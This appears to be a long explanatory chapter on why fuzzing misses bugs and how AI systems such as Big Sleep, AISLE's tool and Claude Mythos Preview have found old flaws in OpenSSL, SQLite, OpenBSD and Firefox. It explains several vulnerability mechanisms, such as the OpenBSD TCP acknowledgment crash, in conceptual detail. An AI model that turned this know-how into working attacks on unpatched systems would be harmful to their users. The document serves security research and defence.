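What fuzzing finds can depend a lot on the harness. OpenSSL is one of the most heavily fuzzed projects in OSS-Fuzz, yet CVE-2024-9143 had probably been in its code for two decades, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024). OSS-Fuzz found the flaw only after a language model wrote new harnesses.

The flaw was in code for an uncommon kind of elliptic-curve cryptography, which does arithmetic on polynomials such as x³ + x + 1, where every coefficient is 0 or 1. To keep the results from growing, the code divides them by a fixed "field polynomial" and keeps the remainder. A valid field polynomial can't be a product of smaller ones, so it must end in 1; otherwise x would divide every term. OpenSSL didn't reject field polynomials without that final 1. Such polynomials could make the code read or write outside the memory set aside for the calculation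 (OpenSSL, 2024).

Ordinary use of OpenSSL couldn't trigger the error. All the protocols its developers knew of either allow only a list of standard curves or encode the polynomial in a way that can't represent one without the final 1. This is true of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a harness that fed them to OpenSSL would never have produced the bad value. The fuzzer needed a harness that called the low-level functions directly, and Google believes no existing human-written harness could have found the flaw.

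The AI system did the work that usually takes up a developer's time. It drafted a harness from the function's source code and examples of its use, fixed compilation errors, and ran the harness briefly to remove obvious mistakes. It then helped judge whether a crash came from the project or from the harness. An ordinary fuzzer searched for bugs, whereas in more recent work AI systems find flaws by reading code.

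OpenSSL rated the flaw's severity as Low and left the fix for its next regular releases. It couldn't easily rule out that an attacker could use the flaw to run code, but thought that few if any applications were vulnerable. The encoding that hid the flaw from fuzzers also kept attackers from using it. This won't be true of every flaw in unfuzzed code. GStreamer and the DjVu library, for example, open files from untrusted sources, so attackers may be able to reach flaws in them.

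The OpenSSL flaw was one of 26 vulnerabilities that Google found with AI-written harnesses, in projects that had already received hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. Most, according to SC Media, were out-of-bounds memory reads, the same general type of flaw as Heartbleed. The new harnesses covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects, or about one vulnerability per 14,000 lines. The actual rate was probably higher, because Google hadn't finished sorting through the crashes and expected to find more.

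At least one of the 26 vulnerabilities was in code that fuzzing already covered. Developers had written a harness for a function in cJSON, a small library for reading data, but a new AI-written harness found a vulnerability in the same function. Google points out that running every line doesn't test every combination of settings and data, so a different harness can still find bugs in well-covered code.

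### What "already fuzzed" certifies

Long fuzzing is good evidence that easy memory errors are gone from the code the harnesses exercise. With the right harness and sanitizer, a fuzzer found Heartbleed in five minutes, so an equally easy error is unlikely to remain after the same setup has run for thousands of hours. But fuzzing provides little evidence about code the harnesses don't reach, settings they don't try, or errors the sanitizers can't detect, and none about code that developers have added since.

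Fuzzing for longer may not by itself extend that protection. Shirai and colleagues found almost no correlation between coverage and the number of fuzzing sessions within a typical project. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, the number of lines that the fuzzer ran stayed nearly constant while the code grew, so coverage fell. They conclude that continuous fuzzing steadily increases coverage, because the median across all projects rose with the number of sessions. But that median may have risen partly because the projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz longest were better covered.

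The bugs a fuzzer finds can also get younger even if old ones remain. Bursey and colleagues found that the bugs syzbot discovered in 2022 had been out of its reach for a median of only 17 days, much less than in earlier years. They concluded that syzbot had largely caught up with the bugs it could find. But work on new system call descriptions had slowed since 2020, so fewer old bugs were coming within its reach. The age of newly found bugs is a useful sign that old ones are running out only if people keep extending the search to new code and new kinds of error.

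Judging a project's fuzzing record requires knowing which functions have harnesses, how much code those harnesses cover, which sanitizers were on, and when anyone last tried a new approach. The GitHub researcher aims for more than 90% coverage before moving on to other techniques. GStreamer was fuzzed for seven years at 19% coverage, well below that target. In cJSON, however, the vulnerable function already had a harness, and it took a different harness to find the vulnerability.

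## Why does each new bug cost a fuzzer more than the last?

The first bugs a fuzzer finds tend to be the ones its inputs are most likely to trigger. The remaining bugs can be thousands or millions of times less likely to be triggered, so each new find usually takes more inputs than the one before. A fuzzer that has almost stopped finding bugs may therefore have missed many.

### More machines, a few more bugs

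Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured this slowdown in nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and 25 programs with a known vulnerability, and AFL for at least four days on each of six programs. They concluded that finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines. Finding additional bugs in the same time takes far more machines, because each additional bug multiplies the number needed.

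Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by recording what single machines found and dividing the times by the number of machines, so six hours on one machine stood for 42 seconds on 512. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. When they ran 32 fuzzers that didn't share inputs, these did little better than 32 simpler ones that ignored coverage. Each new bug therefore probably takes more computing power to find than the simulation suggests.

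Dividing the times also guarantees that twice as many machines will find the same bugs in half the time. The real discovery is that the number of bugs a single machine found grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so its finds slowed down, with each doubling of the inputs adding about the same number of bugs. Shirai and colleagues cite a seven-day experiment in which code coverage grew in much the same way.

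A logarithmic curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities that LibFuzzer found. The fit was weaker for AFL, where the curve explained 73 to 98% of the variation in one measure of coverage, mostly because coverage grew even more slowly than the curve predicts.

These fits are less decisive than they look. One of the two vulnerability comparisons covered only one to 32 machines. Over that range, a logarithmic curve would explain 99% of the variation even if the number of bugs actually grew with the fifth root of the number of inputs. With a million times as many inputs, however, the fifth root gives 16 times the original number of bugs, while the logarithmic curve gives only about five times.

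### Why the finds slow down

Suppose each input has a chance p of triggering a particular bug. The chance that a fuzzer has found the bug after n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each input has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug, the chance that the fuzzer has found it is about 10% after 100,000 inputs, 63% after a million and more than 99.99% after ten million. Adding up the chances for all the bugs in a program after a given number of inputs gives the number of bugs the fuzzer should have found by then.

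The result depends on how much the bugs differ. The table compares two imaginary programs with 30 bugs each. In the first, every bug has a chance of one in ten million. In the second, three bugs have a chance of one in a thousand, three have one in ten thousand, and so on down to one in a trillion.

| Inputs | Bugs found if all have the same chance | Bugs found if the chances vary widely |
|---|---|---|
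| 100,000 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| 1 million | 2.9 | 11.2 |
| 10 million | 19.0 | 14.2 |
| 100 million | 30.0 | 17.2 |
| 1 billion | 30.0 | 20.2 |

In the first program, the fuzzer finds almost nothing for a while and then nearly everything. In the second, the fuzzer finds three more bugs with every tenfold increase in inputs, so reaching each new bug takes about 2.15 times as many total inputs as reaching the one before. After a billion inputs, about ten bugs remain, but the fuzzer would need more than a billion additional inputs to find the next one.

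The chance of triggering a bug at random could easily vary this much between bugs in real programs, since each additional byte that must have one exact value divides that chance by 256.

Böhme and Falk tested this explanation with a simulation in which the bugs' chances of being found varied over 32 doublings. The number found grew by about the same amount with each doubling of the machines when there were 1,000 bugs, but not when there was only one. They present the simulation as an explanation rather than a proof because they chose the chances themselves.

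### What does a doubling buy?

Böhme and Falk illustrate their law with an imaginary case. Google has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month and finds five new critical bugs. Since 100 is about 6.64 doublings, a logarithmic law gives

5 ÷ 6.64 ≈ 0.75 bugs per doubling

Each additional bug therefore takes about 2.5 times as many machines.

The paper's introduction instead gives an attacker with twice as many machines a chance of about 15% or less of finding another bug once Google has fixed the five. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but 15% is log 2 ÷ log 100, which is the share of the five-bug gain that comes from one doubling, not the chance of finding a bug. That share is an average of 0.75 bugs, which means a chance of about 53% of finding at least one if finds are independent.

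The attacker's chances may be even better, because the law applies to the total number of inputs tried. An attacker who uses different random inputs adds to Google's total. With twice Google's machines, the attacker triples that total and should find about 1.2 bugs that Google missed. With as many machines as Google, the attacker doubles it and should find 0.75. This calculation applies to simple fuzzers whose inputs don't depend on earlier results.

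### A power-law model

Zhao and Liu (2016), in *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, studied 363 distinct bugs from 60,000 fuzzing runs on Linux programs. Their fuzzer changed random bits in sample files and didn't use coverage to guide its choices. A small number of bugs caused a large share of the 4,000 crashes, while most caused only a few each.

They described this pattern with a power law. If the bugs are ranked from easiest to hardest to trigger, the chance of triggering bug number i is proportional to

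1 / i^α

The exponent α was 2.21 for ffmpeg and 3.53 for jpegtran, which edits JPEG images. With an exponent of 2.21, the 20th bug is 4.6 times harder to trigger than the 10th, and the 40th is 4.6 times harder than the 20th.

In this model, the number of bugs found grows roughly as n^(1/α), where n is the number of runs. Finding twice as many bugs takes about 4.6 times as many runs for ffmpeg and 11.6 times as many for jpegtran. Under a logarithmic law, it would take far more. If each new bug takes 2.5 times as many inputs as the last, as in the Google example, going from 20 bugs to 40 takes about 100 million times as many inputs.

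Both papers use the term "power law" for the chances of triggering each bug, but with different meanings. In Böhme and Falk's simulation, the chance falls by a roughly constant factor from each bug to the next. In Zhao and Liu's model, that factor approaches one, so the next bug is never much harder to trigger than the last.

Zhao and Liu's model predicted the number of finds well for five of the six programs with more than 20 bugs. But Zhao and Liu couldn't know any bug's true rank, because undiscovered bugs might rank above it. They therefore chose the exponents by simulation and couldn't use the standard tests of fit.

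A third kind of curve fits fuzzing data. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* reports that a model in which every bug is equally likely to be found fits real finds reasonably well, and that one with three groups of bugs, each with a different chance of being found, fits almost perfectly. Both curves level off because the models contain a fixed number of bugs. The author warns that the method can't predict how many bugs other fuzzers could find.

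A curve that fits the bugs found so far is a poor guide to how many remain. A logarithmic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off can all fit the same early data but predict very different numbers of later finds.

### The chance that the next input shows something new

It is easier to estimate how soon a fuzzer will find something new than how much is left to find. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method for this from ecology, where researchers use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species they have missed. The Good-Turing estimate is

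chance that the next input shows something new ≈ things seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs

Suppose a fuzzer has run 1,000 inputs, and five of them each did something that none of the others did. An input picked at random from the 1,000 has a 0.5% chance of being one of those five, and so of having done something the other 999 did not. The next input the fuzzer runs should have about the same chance of doing something new.

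Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads JPEG images, by counting the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in ten million. At the fuzzer's speed, that meant one new path about every 15 minutes.

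The time since the last find is a much worse guide. It was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark but only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, although new paths had become about nine times rarer by then.

The fuzzer hadn't crashed the library in either period. Since a crash would count as something new, the Good-Turing estimate also gives an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one, which is more informative than reporting that no crash occurred.

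Many bugs can remain even when the next input is unlikely to trigger a new one. If a program had 1,000 bugs, and an input had a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering each, the chance that the next input would trigger any of them would be about one in a billion. After 124.8 million inputs, a fuzzer would probably have found none of them.

Estimates of the total are less reliable. Böhme used the numbers of paths seen once and seen twice to estimate how many paths the fuzzer could eventually find in libjpeg-turbo. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370, and those at 24 hours about 5,200. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and seemed nearly finished, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low.

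A sudden breakthrough can also make a forecast wrong. Ten minutes into fuzzing the same library, Böhme's method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes, but it reached 83.3%. A smooth curve also won't predict the bursts of finds that Ding and Le Goues observed.

Even an accurate Good-Turing estimate applies only to the fuzzer that produced the data. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using the estimate to assess the risk from an attacker, but only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient.

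### Do people and AI systems that read code face the same law?

The chance of finding a bug depends on the search method as well as the bug. A talk published by Never Work in Theory (2023) gives the example of a program that fails only on the text "bad!". A fuzzer that generates four random characters needs about four billion tries to produce it. One that starts from "bad?" and changes one character at random needs about 1,000.

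The security researcher Cornelius Aschermann similarly argued in reply to Böhme and Falk that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, and that better fuzzing methods can reduce the work needed to find it by orders of magnitude. With Heartbleed, switching fuzzers cut the search from hours to minutes.

Reading the code can reveal bugs that a fuzzer is unlikely to find. The divide-by-zero error that a fuzzer missed in a small web server, for example, is easy to see in the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a more important kind of bug, which lets an attacker escape the protected process that displays web pages. These bugs are very hard to find by fuzzing, and Mozilla says AI analysis covers this part of Firefox much more thoroughly.

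Readers have their own difficult bugs, such as the mismatch between two distant parts of sudo. If their chances of finding different bugs also vary widely, their finds should slow down too. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found this pattern in repeated attempts by language models to solve math problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with more attempts. Average progress across many problems was much slower and followed a power law, because the models had almost no chance of solving some of them. In similar tests of attempts to get past models' safeguards, very small chances of success were too rare for one model, and its results didn't follow a power law.

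Lohn and Jackson argued in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) that human searchers slow down much less than fuzzers. They assumed that the rate of finding bugs falls over time as 1/t^α, where α is 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for people in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reports. The total number of bugs found levels off if α is above 1, so in their model fuzzers run out of new bugs within months while people keep finding them for years.

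However, the fuzzer exponents come from Zhao and Liu, whose α describes how the chance of triggering a bug falls with the bug's rank, not how finds fall over time. Converting them to a decline over time, using 1 − 1/α, gives exponents of 0.5 to 0.75. People still slow down less than fuzzers, but the gap is much smaller, and neither runs out of bugs in the model. The bounty figure also depends on how many people take part each week.

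To test whether an AI reader follows a similar law, researchers could have one model search the same unchanged code many times, starting from scratch each time. They would count the distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities found after one search, two, four and so on. If each doubling of the number of searches added the same number of vulnerabilities, that would support a logarithmic law. If the count leveled off, that would suggest the model had found nearly everything it could find that way, and a different model could then show whether more remained.

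Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, ran a similar test on 110 small Python functions that contained errors. One reading by an AI model flagged 10.7% of them, and eight readings together flagged 30.0%. The eighth reading added 1.9 percentage points, as expected if the total grew with the square root of the number of readings. If each doubling had added the same amount, the eighth reading would have added about 1.2 points.

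This is limited evidence about vulnerabilities in large projects, because the functions were short, their errors weren't chosen for their effect on security, and the eight readings also flagged 16% of the correct functions. Another model's results leveled off almost immediately, but Dong had set its randomness to zero, so it nearly always gave the same answer. A curve can therefore flatten because the searcher is repeating itself rather than because it has found everything it can.

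Some evidence also comes from whole projects. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that repeated AI searches were well described by a model with a stable core of likely findings and an infinite pool of rare ones. In one experiment in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026), three AI audits of a library found 38 defects that weren't yet public, ten of them each found by only one audit. By the Good-Turing method, which can also be applied to such searches, a fourth audit should have found about three more.

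Three or eight searches are too few to tell which law applies. The curves for fuzzers looked alike over a 32-fold range, so a convincing test would need hundreds of searches of the same code.

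## What have AI systems found in code already searched?

Since 2024, AI systems have found vulnerabilities in some of the most closely examined open-source projects, including flaws that had been in OpenSSL and OpenBSD for more than 25 years. These systems read code much as a human researcher does, then run the program to test for suspected flaws. The companies behind them have published their best finds but little about failed searches, so less is known about what the systems miss than about what they can find.

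### How an AI system searches code

An AI search system combines a language model with tools for running and inspecting software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple one. The AI company Anthropic used it to test Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. It works roughly like this:

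1. Researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet access.
2. The model rates each source file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5.
3. A separate copy of the model starts on each file, highest ratings first, with a short request to find a vulnerability.
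4. The copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where it might fail, builds a test and runs it. If the program behaves correctly, the copy revises the hypothesis or tries another.
5. The copy reports either that it found nothing or that it found a vulnerability, with an input that triggers it.
6. Another copy reads each report and discards bugs that aren't real or hardly matter.

Running the tests made this practical. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for vulnerabilities in high-risk Firefox code without running it, but too many of their reports were wrong. A model that has to make the program fail can discard most of its own mistakes, and for memory errors a sanitizer can confirm whether the error is real. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real.

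This kind of search avoids several of fuzzing's blind spots. The model can write a test for whatever code it is reading, so it doesn't need an existing harness. It can work backward from a suspicious line to an input that reaches it, instead of relying on random changes to find one. It can also detect errors that cause no crash, such as a tool that doesn't behave as documented.

Human reviewers can do all of this too, but they have less time. A company can run a separate copy of the model on each file in a project.

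Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them, so their results provide less evidence about flaws that leave the program running normally. Results also vary between runs, so the Chrome security team searches the same code repeatedly, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

### Big Sleep's first find

This work is usually traced to Big Sleep, a system built by Google's Project Zero security team and its AI lab DeepMind. In October 2024, Big Sleep found a memory error in SQLite, a database program. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software.

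Big Sleep started from recent changes to SQLite. The researchers removed the trivial ones and asked the system to look for related problems that each remaining change had left unfixed. They reasoned that a past bug probably has another like it nearby.

In the successful run, the system read a large change to how SQLite plans searches and guessed that the code might mishandle certain search conditions. Its first test failed because that copy of SQLite lacked a component the test needed. The system then looked for a built-in component that would run the same code, rewrote the test and crashed the program.

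The crash came from a slightly different bug than the one the AI system had flagged as possible. SQLite uses the number −1 to mark a special kind of column, but one function treated it as an ordinary column number and so wrote to memory just before the start of a list.

The SQLite flaw was recent, and the developers fixed it the day they learned of it, before it had appeared in an official release. The case is interesting because fuzzers had missed the flaw. OSS-Fuzz's harness left out the component that contained it, and another harness used an older copy of the function, from before the flaw was introduced.

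Project Zero then tried to find the flaw again with the fuzzer AFL, using a suitable target and sample inputs that contained the necessary keywords. AFL found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. Code coverage seemed to be a poor guide to this bug, and AFL needed a sample very close to the failing input.

The researchers thought that a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as Big Sleep at the time. AFL is badly suited to database commands because SQLite immediately rejects most randomly altered ones.

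Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025, which Google said was "only known to threat actors", according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* describes more flaws in popular software, mostly open source, with possible impacts from low to high.

### Twelve flaws in one OpenSSL release

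On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities, rating one High, one Moderate and ten Low. AISLE, a security startup, said its AI system had found all of them. OpenSSL's advisory credits AISLE researchers with reporting all twelve, and another researcher independently reported the Moderate flaw 33 days after AISLE did. The advisory doesn't mention AI, so the evidence that AI found the flaws comes from AISLE.

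OpenSSL was a hard target. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, notes in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* that fuzzers had spent millions of processor hours on it and that teams including Google's had audited it for more than two decades.

Three of the twelve flaws date from 1998 to 2000, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (Fort, 2026). One is older than OpenSSL, which inherited it from a 1990s library, SSLeay. OpenSSL's advisory lists the affected versions but not when the flaws were introduced. Exactly three flaws, all rated Low, affect the oldest version listed, 1.0.2, which was released in 2015. This is consistent with Fort's dates but doesn't confirm them.

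The more serious flaws were younger. The High-severity flaw affects only versions 3.0 (released in 2021) and later, and the Moderate one affects only 3.4 and later. In the autumn of 2025, AISLE had already reported an older Moderate flaw, which Fort dates to 2009.

The three oldest flaws were all in code that gets little attention. One was in an output filter that OpenSSL's own command-line programs typically use only on VMS, an old operating system. Another was in a set of functions that OpenSSL considers outdated and advises developers to replace. The third was in code that reads a file format people mostly use to store their own private keys, so the files rarely come from strangers.

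Some of AISLE's finds were errors that a fuzzer looking for crashes would not have noticed:

- A command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of some larger files but reported success.
- An encryption function could leave up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted.
- A signature calculation, fixed in 2025, took slightly different amounts of time in a way that might have revealed a private key.

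According to Fort, people choose the targets and oversee the system but don't look for the vulnerabilities. On prominent projects they also check the reports and fixes, though these checks rarely change anything. AISLE says the release included its system's fixes for five of the twelve flaws, and OpenSSL credits AISLE researchers with work on five fixes. AISLE's announcements don't give the cost of the search.

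"Twelve out of twelve" counts only the flaws that OpenSSL announced that day, and Fort acknowledges that nobody knows how many its code contains. The search had also missed some problems. In February 2026, an engineer at another company reported that the High flaw affected a second type of message, and OpenSSL updated its advisory. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the project fixed seven more vulnerabilities in April, five of them found by AISLE and all five rated Low.

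OpenSSL may also have unusually many bugs to find. One reader of Fort's post suspected that its code was in poor condition for such an important project, and repeated a claim that none of the twelve flaws affected BoringSSL, Google's own version of OpenSSL. If that is right, a well-known, heavily audited library can still be in much worse condition than a close relative, and findings in one shouldn't be assumed to apply to the other.

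### Two errors in OpenBSD that mattered only together

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues had found by April 2026 was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could use the bug to crash any OpenBSD computer that accepted connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

TCP numbers the bytes it sends so the receiver can report which ones have arrived. In 1998, OpenBSD added a feature that lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, so the sender resends only the missing ones. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one gap, from 11 to 14.

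When OpenBSD received an acknowledgment, it checked that the end of the range was plausible, but not the start. This was usually harmless because, for example, acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The code that updated the list also had a bug. A single acknowledgment could remove the only gap in the list and also require a new gap at the end. In that case, OpenBSD tried to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted, which crashed the whole system.

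That combination looked impossible but could occur. It required the start of the acknowledged range to be at or before the start of the gap and also after the highest byte acknowledged so far. TCP's sequence numbers go back to zero after about four billion, and OpenBSD's method of comparing two of them worked only if they were reasonably close together. They always are in genuine traffic, but OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so it could receive a number far enough away to pass both tests.

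Looking at each error alone, a reviewer could have correctly shown that the missing check did no harm and that nothing would trigger the bad update. The sudo flaw stayed hidden for much the same reason, but to find this one, a reviewer also had to notice that an arithmetic shortcut, safe for all normal traffic, connected the two errors.

The model found the flaw with no human help after the initial prompt. People had chosen OpenBSD and built the search system, and Anthropic usually had professionals check the most severe findings before it reported them.

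Anthropic ran the search about a thousand times on OpenBSD for a total of less than $20,000. This flaw was the most serious finding, and there were several dozen others. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw.

### The 271 fixes in Firefox 150

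Mozilla released Firefox 150 on April 21, 2026, with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that an ordinary action such as visiting a web page could trigger the flaw, while a moderate one also requires unusual steps by the user.

Mozilla groups bugs reported by its own staff under shared CVE records, so these 271 bugs don't each have their own. For this release, it put 316 bugs under three records, in groups of 154, 55 and 107. The total is higher than 271 because the groups also include bugs that Mozilla found by fuzzing, by hand or with other models. Mozilla (2026) separately credits one more high-impact flaw in the same release to a team from Anthropic using Claude.

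Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across its April releases, compared with roughly 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's AI searches found about 345 of them, or four fifths. These were the 271 bugs already mentioned and about two thirds of another 111 that Mozilla found itself. Fuzzing and other established methods found the rest of the 111, and outsiders reported the remaining 41.

Mozilla published a dozen of the bug reports early to show what the system was finding. One flaw, in code that converts documents between formats, was 20 years old. Another, in the code for captions on web forms, was 15 years old and appeared only when unusual conditions coincided in distant parts of the browser. A third, which fuzzers had missed for years, needed only a tiny test page with a very long table, whose row count overflowed the space set aside for it.

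At least one of the published flaws was a misplaced assumption rather than a memory error. Firefox displays web pages in a restricted process and keeps its privileges in a separate main process. An attacker who had already taken over the restricted process could have used it to make the main process open an image of the attacker's choice. Opening an image is normal behavior, so finding the flaw required the model to work out where the image came from and whether the main process should trust it. Finding Shellshock also required working out whether input came from a trusted source.

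People did much of the work. Mozilla's engineers watched the early searches, adjusted the instructions and built the system that removed duplicates and tracked each bug. They still helped choose which files to search. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The increase from 22 to 271 doesn't measure how much better the newer model was, because Mozilla built its own search system between the two searches and says this also made a large difference. A reader of LWN's *Firefox* (2026) objected that a fair comparison would run both models on the same code under the same conditions.

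Another reader pointed out that the 271 bugs would be less impressive if Mozilla had picked them out of 27,100 reports. That seems unlikely, since the system had to reproduce each bug with a test, but Mozilla hasn't said how many reports its engineers rejected.

In early 2026, Google's AI system found a flaw in Chrome that had been there for more than 13 years and could have let a compromised web page process read files on the user's computer. SecurityWeek gives its severity score as 9.8. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined, although that total isn't limited to bugs found by AI.

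Google still finds fuzzing especially effective at catching bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code. AI can find at least some of these bugs too, such as Mozilla's 15-year-old caption bug.

### Neglected code or hard flaws?

| Find | Age | Severity | Human work | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 2024 | Not yet released | Exploitable memory error | Chose the project and the changes to start from | None |
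| OpenSSL, January 2026 | Three of twelve flaws about 25–27 years | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low (the oldest three all Low) | Chose the project, oversaw the system, checked reports | None |
| OpenBSD, 2026 | 27 years | Remote crash | Chose the project, wrote the first prompt | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs |
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | Examples of 15 and 20 years | 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low | Built the system, helped choose files, managed the fixes | None |
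| Chrome, early 2026 | One flaw over 13 years | 9.8 out of 10 | Built the system | None |

Some of these flaws were in neglected code, and others were hard to recognize. The three oldest OpenSSL flaws were in code that few people had reason to examine, and the SQLite flaw was in a component that the main fuzzing harness left out. The OpenBSD flaw was in network code, which is central to the system, but a careful reader could have looked at the error and dismissed it.

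In the announcement quoted by LWN, Mozilla said it had found no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. That is a very broad claim for a search that had been running for only weeks. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This fits the published cases, which are all fairly easy to follow once explained.

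If top researchers could have found these flaws, the main thing lacking was expert attention. An expert would have had to investigate thousands of details that looked harmless to find the few that weren't. AI makes that kind of attention much easier to get.

However, a more skilled model finds more bugs in the same number of attempts. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, giving each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters the code. Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused at most about 275 crashes. Mythos Preview caused about 600, and in ten cases it gained full control of what the program did next.

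This suggests that a project searched thoroughly with one model may still have flaws that the next model can find, though more attempts with the older models might have closed some of the gap.

### Searches that found little

In the same test, Mythos Preview caused no crash in more than 90% of its attempts. This figure is more informative than a list of famous finds because Anthropic reported the results of every attempt, not just the successes. But an attempt that found nothing doesn't show that the code was sound, since each entry point got only one try.

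Mozilla describes another kind of failure, in which an AI system looked for flaws that no longer existed. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's restricted process by tampering with the built-in templates from which the browser creates objects. Mozilla then redesigned the main process so that these templates could not be changed, rather than fixing each bug separately. It later saw in its logs that the AI system had tried many times to tamper with the templates, without success.

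AISLE says that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic found no vulnerabilities in curl that received a CVE record, and that its own system then found six. AISLE competes with both companies, so it has an interest in the comparison. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat one company's failure to find vulnerabilities as evidence that a project has none.

Reports like these are rare. A company gains little by announcing that it spent $20,000 on a project and found nothing, and an outsider can't tell how many such searches there have been. If a company searched 100 projects and published the three with the oldest flaws, readers could easily think that almost every project had an old flaw.

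### How far to trust the reports

Some claims were impossible to check when the companies made them. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but projects had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Anthropic withheld details of the rest and published digital fingerprints of some reports. Once it releases those reports, anyone can use the fingerprints to confirm that they existed in April, but not that they are correct.

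Carlini and colleagues estimate that the model found more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities, if its other reports are as accurate as the 198 that outside experts checked. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those reports and were within one level in 98%. But Anthropic sent them its highest-severity bugs first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

Fort argues that totals like this matter less than whether independent maintainers confirmed the flaws and released fixes. By that standard, the OpenSSL and Firefox cases are the strongest, because the projects fixed the flaws and rated their severity. These cases don't show that AI reports are usually right, though. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports after receiving a large number of worthless ones written with AI.

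Lbath and colleagues found the same spread across published work, with some systems about as accurate as experts and others producing large numbers of invalid reports. They judge a system by the share of its reports that prove correct, because anyone can check a report but nobody knows how many flaws the system missed. A system would therefore get a perfect score if its only report was correct, even if it missed a hundred other flaws.

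The ages deserve particular caution because they mostly come from the finders, and a 27-year-old flaw attracts more attention than a three-year-old one. Carlini and colleagues say many of their finds were ten or twenty years old, and Mozilla says it chose its dozen examples somewhat arbitrarily, but neither gives the ages of all the flaws found. A flaw's age can also depend on whether it is counted from the original mistake or from when the code became vulnerable. In the video library FFmpeg, for example, a mistake from 2003 became a vulnerability only when developers reorganized the code in 2010.

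Some of the largest reported ages come from secondhand sources. In October 2026, an AI system called Cipher found four flaws in EPICS, software that controls particle accelerators and other scientific equipment. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes a commentator from another security company, who says the flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old and the search took under four hours. The commentator also says that researchers used to concentrate on famous products because unfamiliar software took months to audit. If EPICS was among the software they passed over, this case shows how long flaws can last in code that few people have examined, rather than in code that has been searched repeatedly.

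Jacobson reports in *AI helps uncover critical flaw in ubiquitous internet software* that AI also helped find a critical flaw in Java in November 2026. Java is far more widely used than EPICS, but the flaw would be evidence of longevity only if the code's history showed that the flaw was old.

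## How often do separate searchers find the same flaw?

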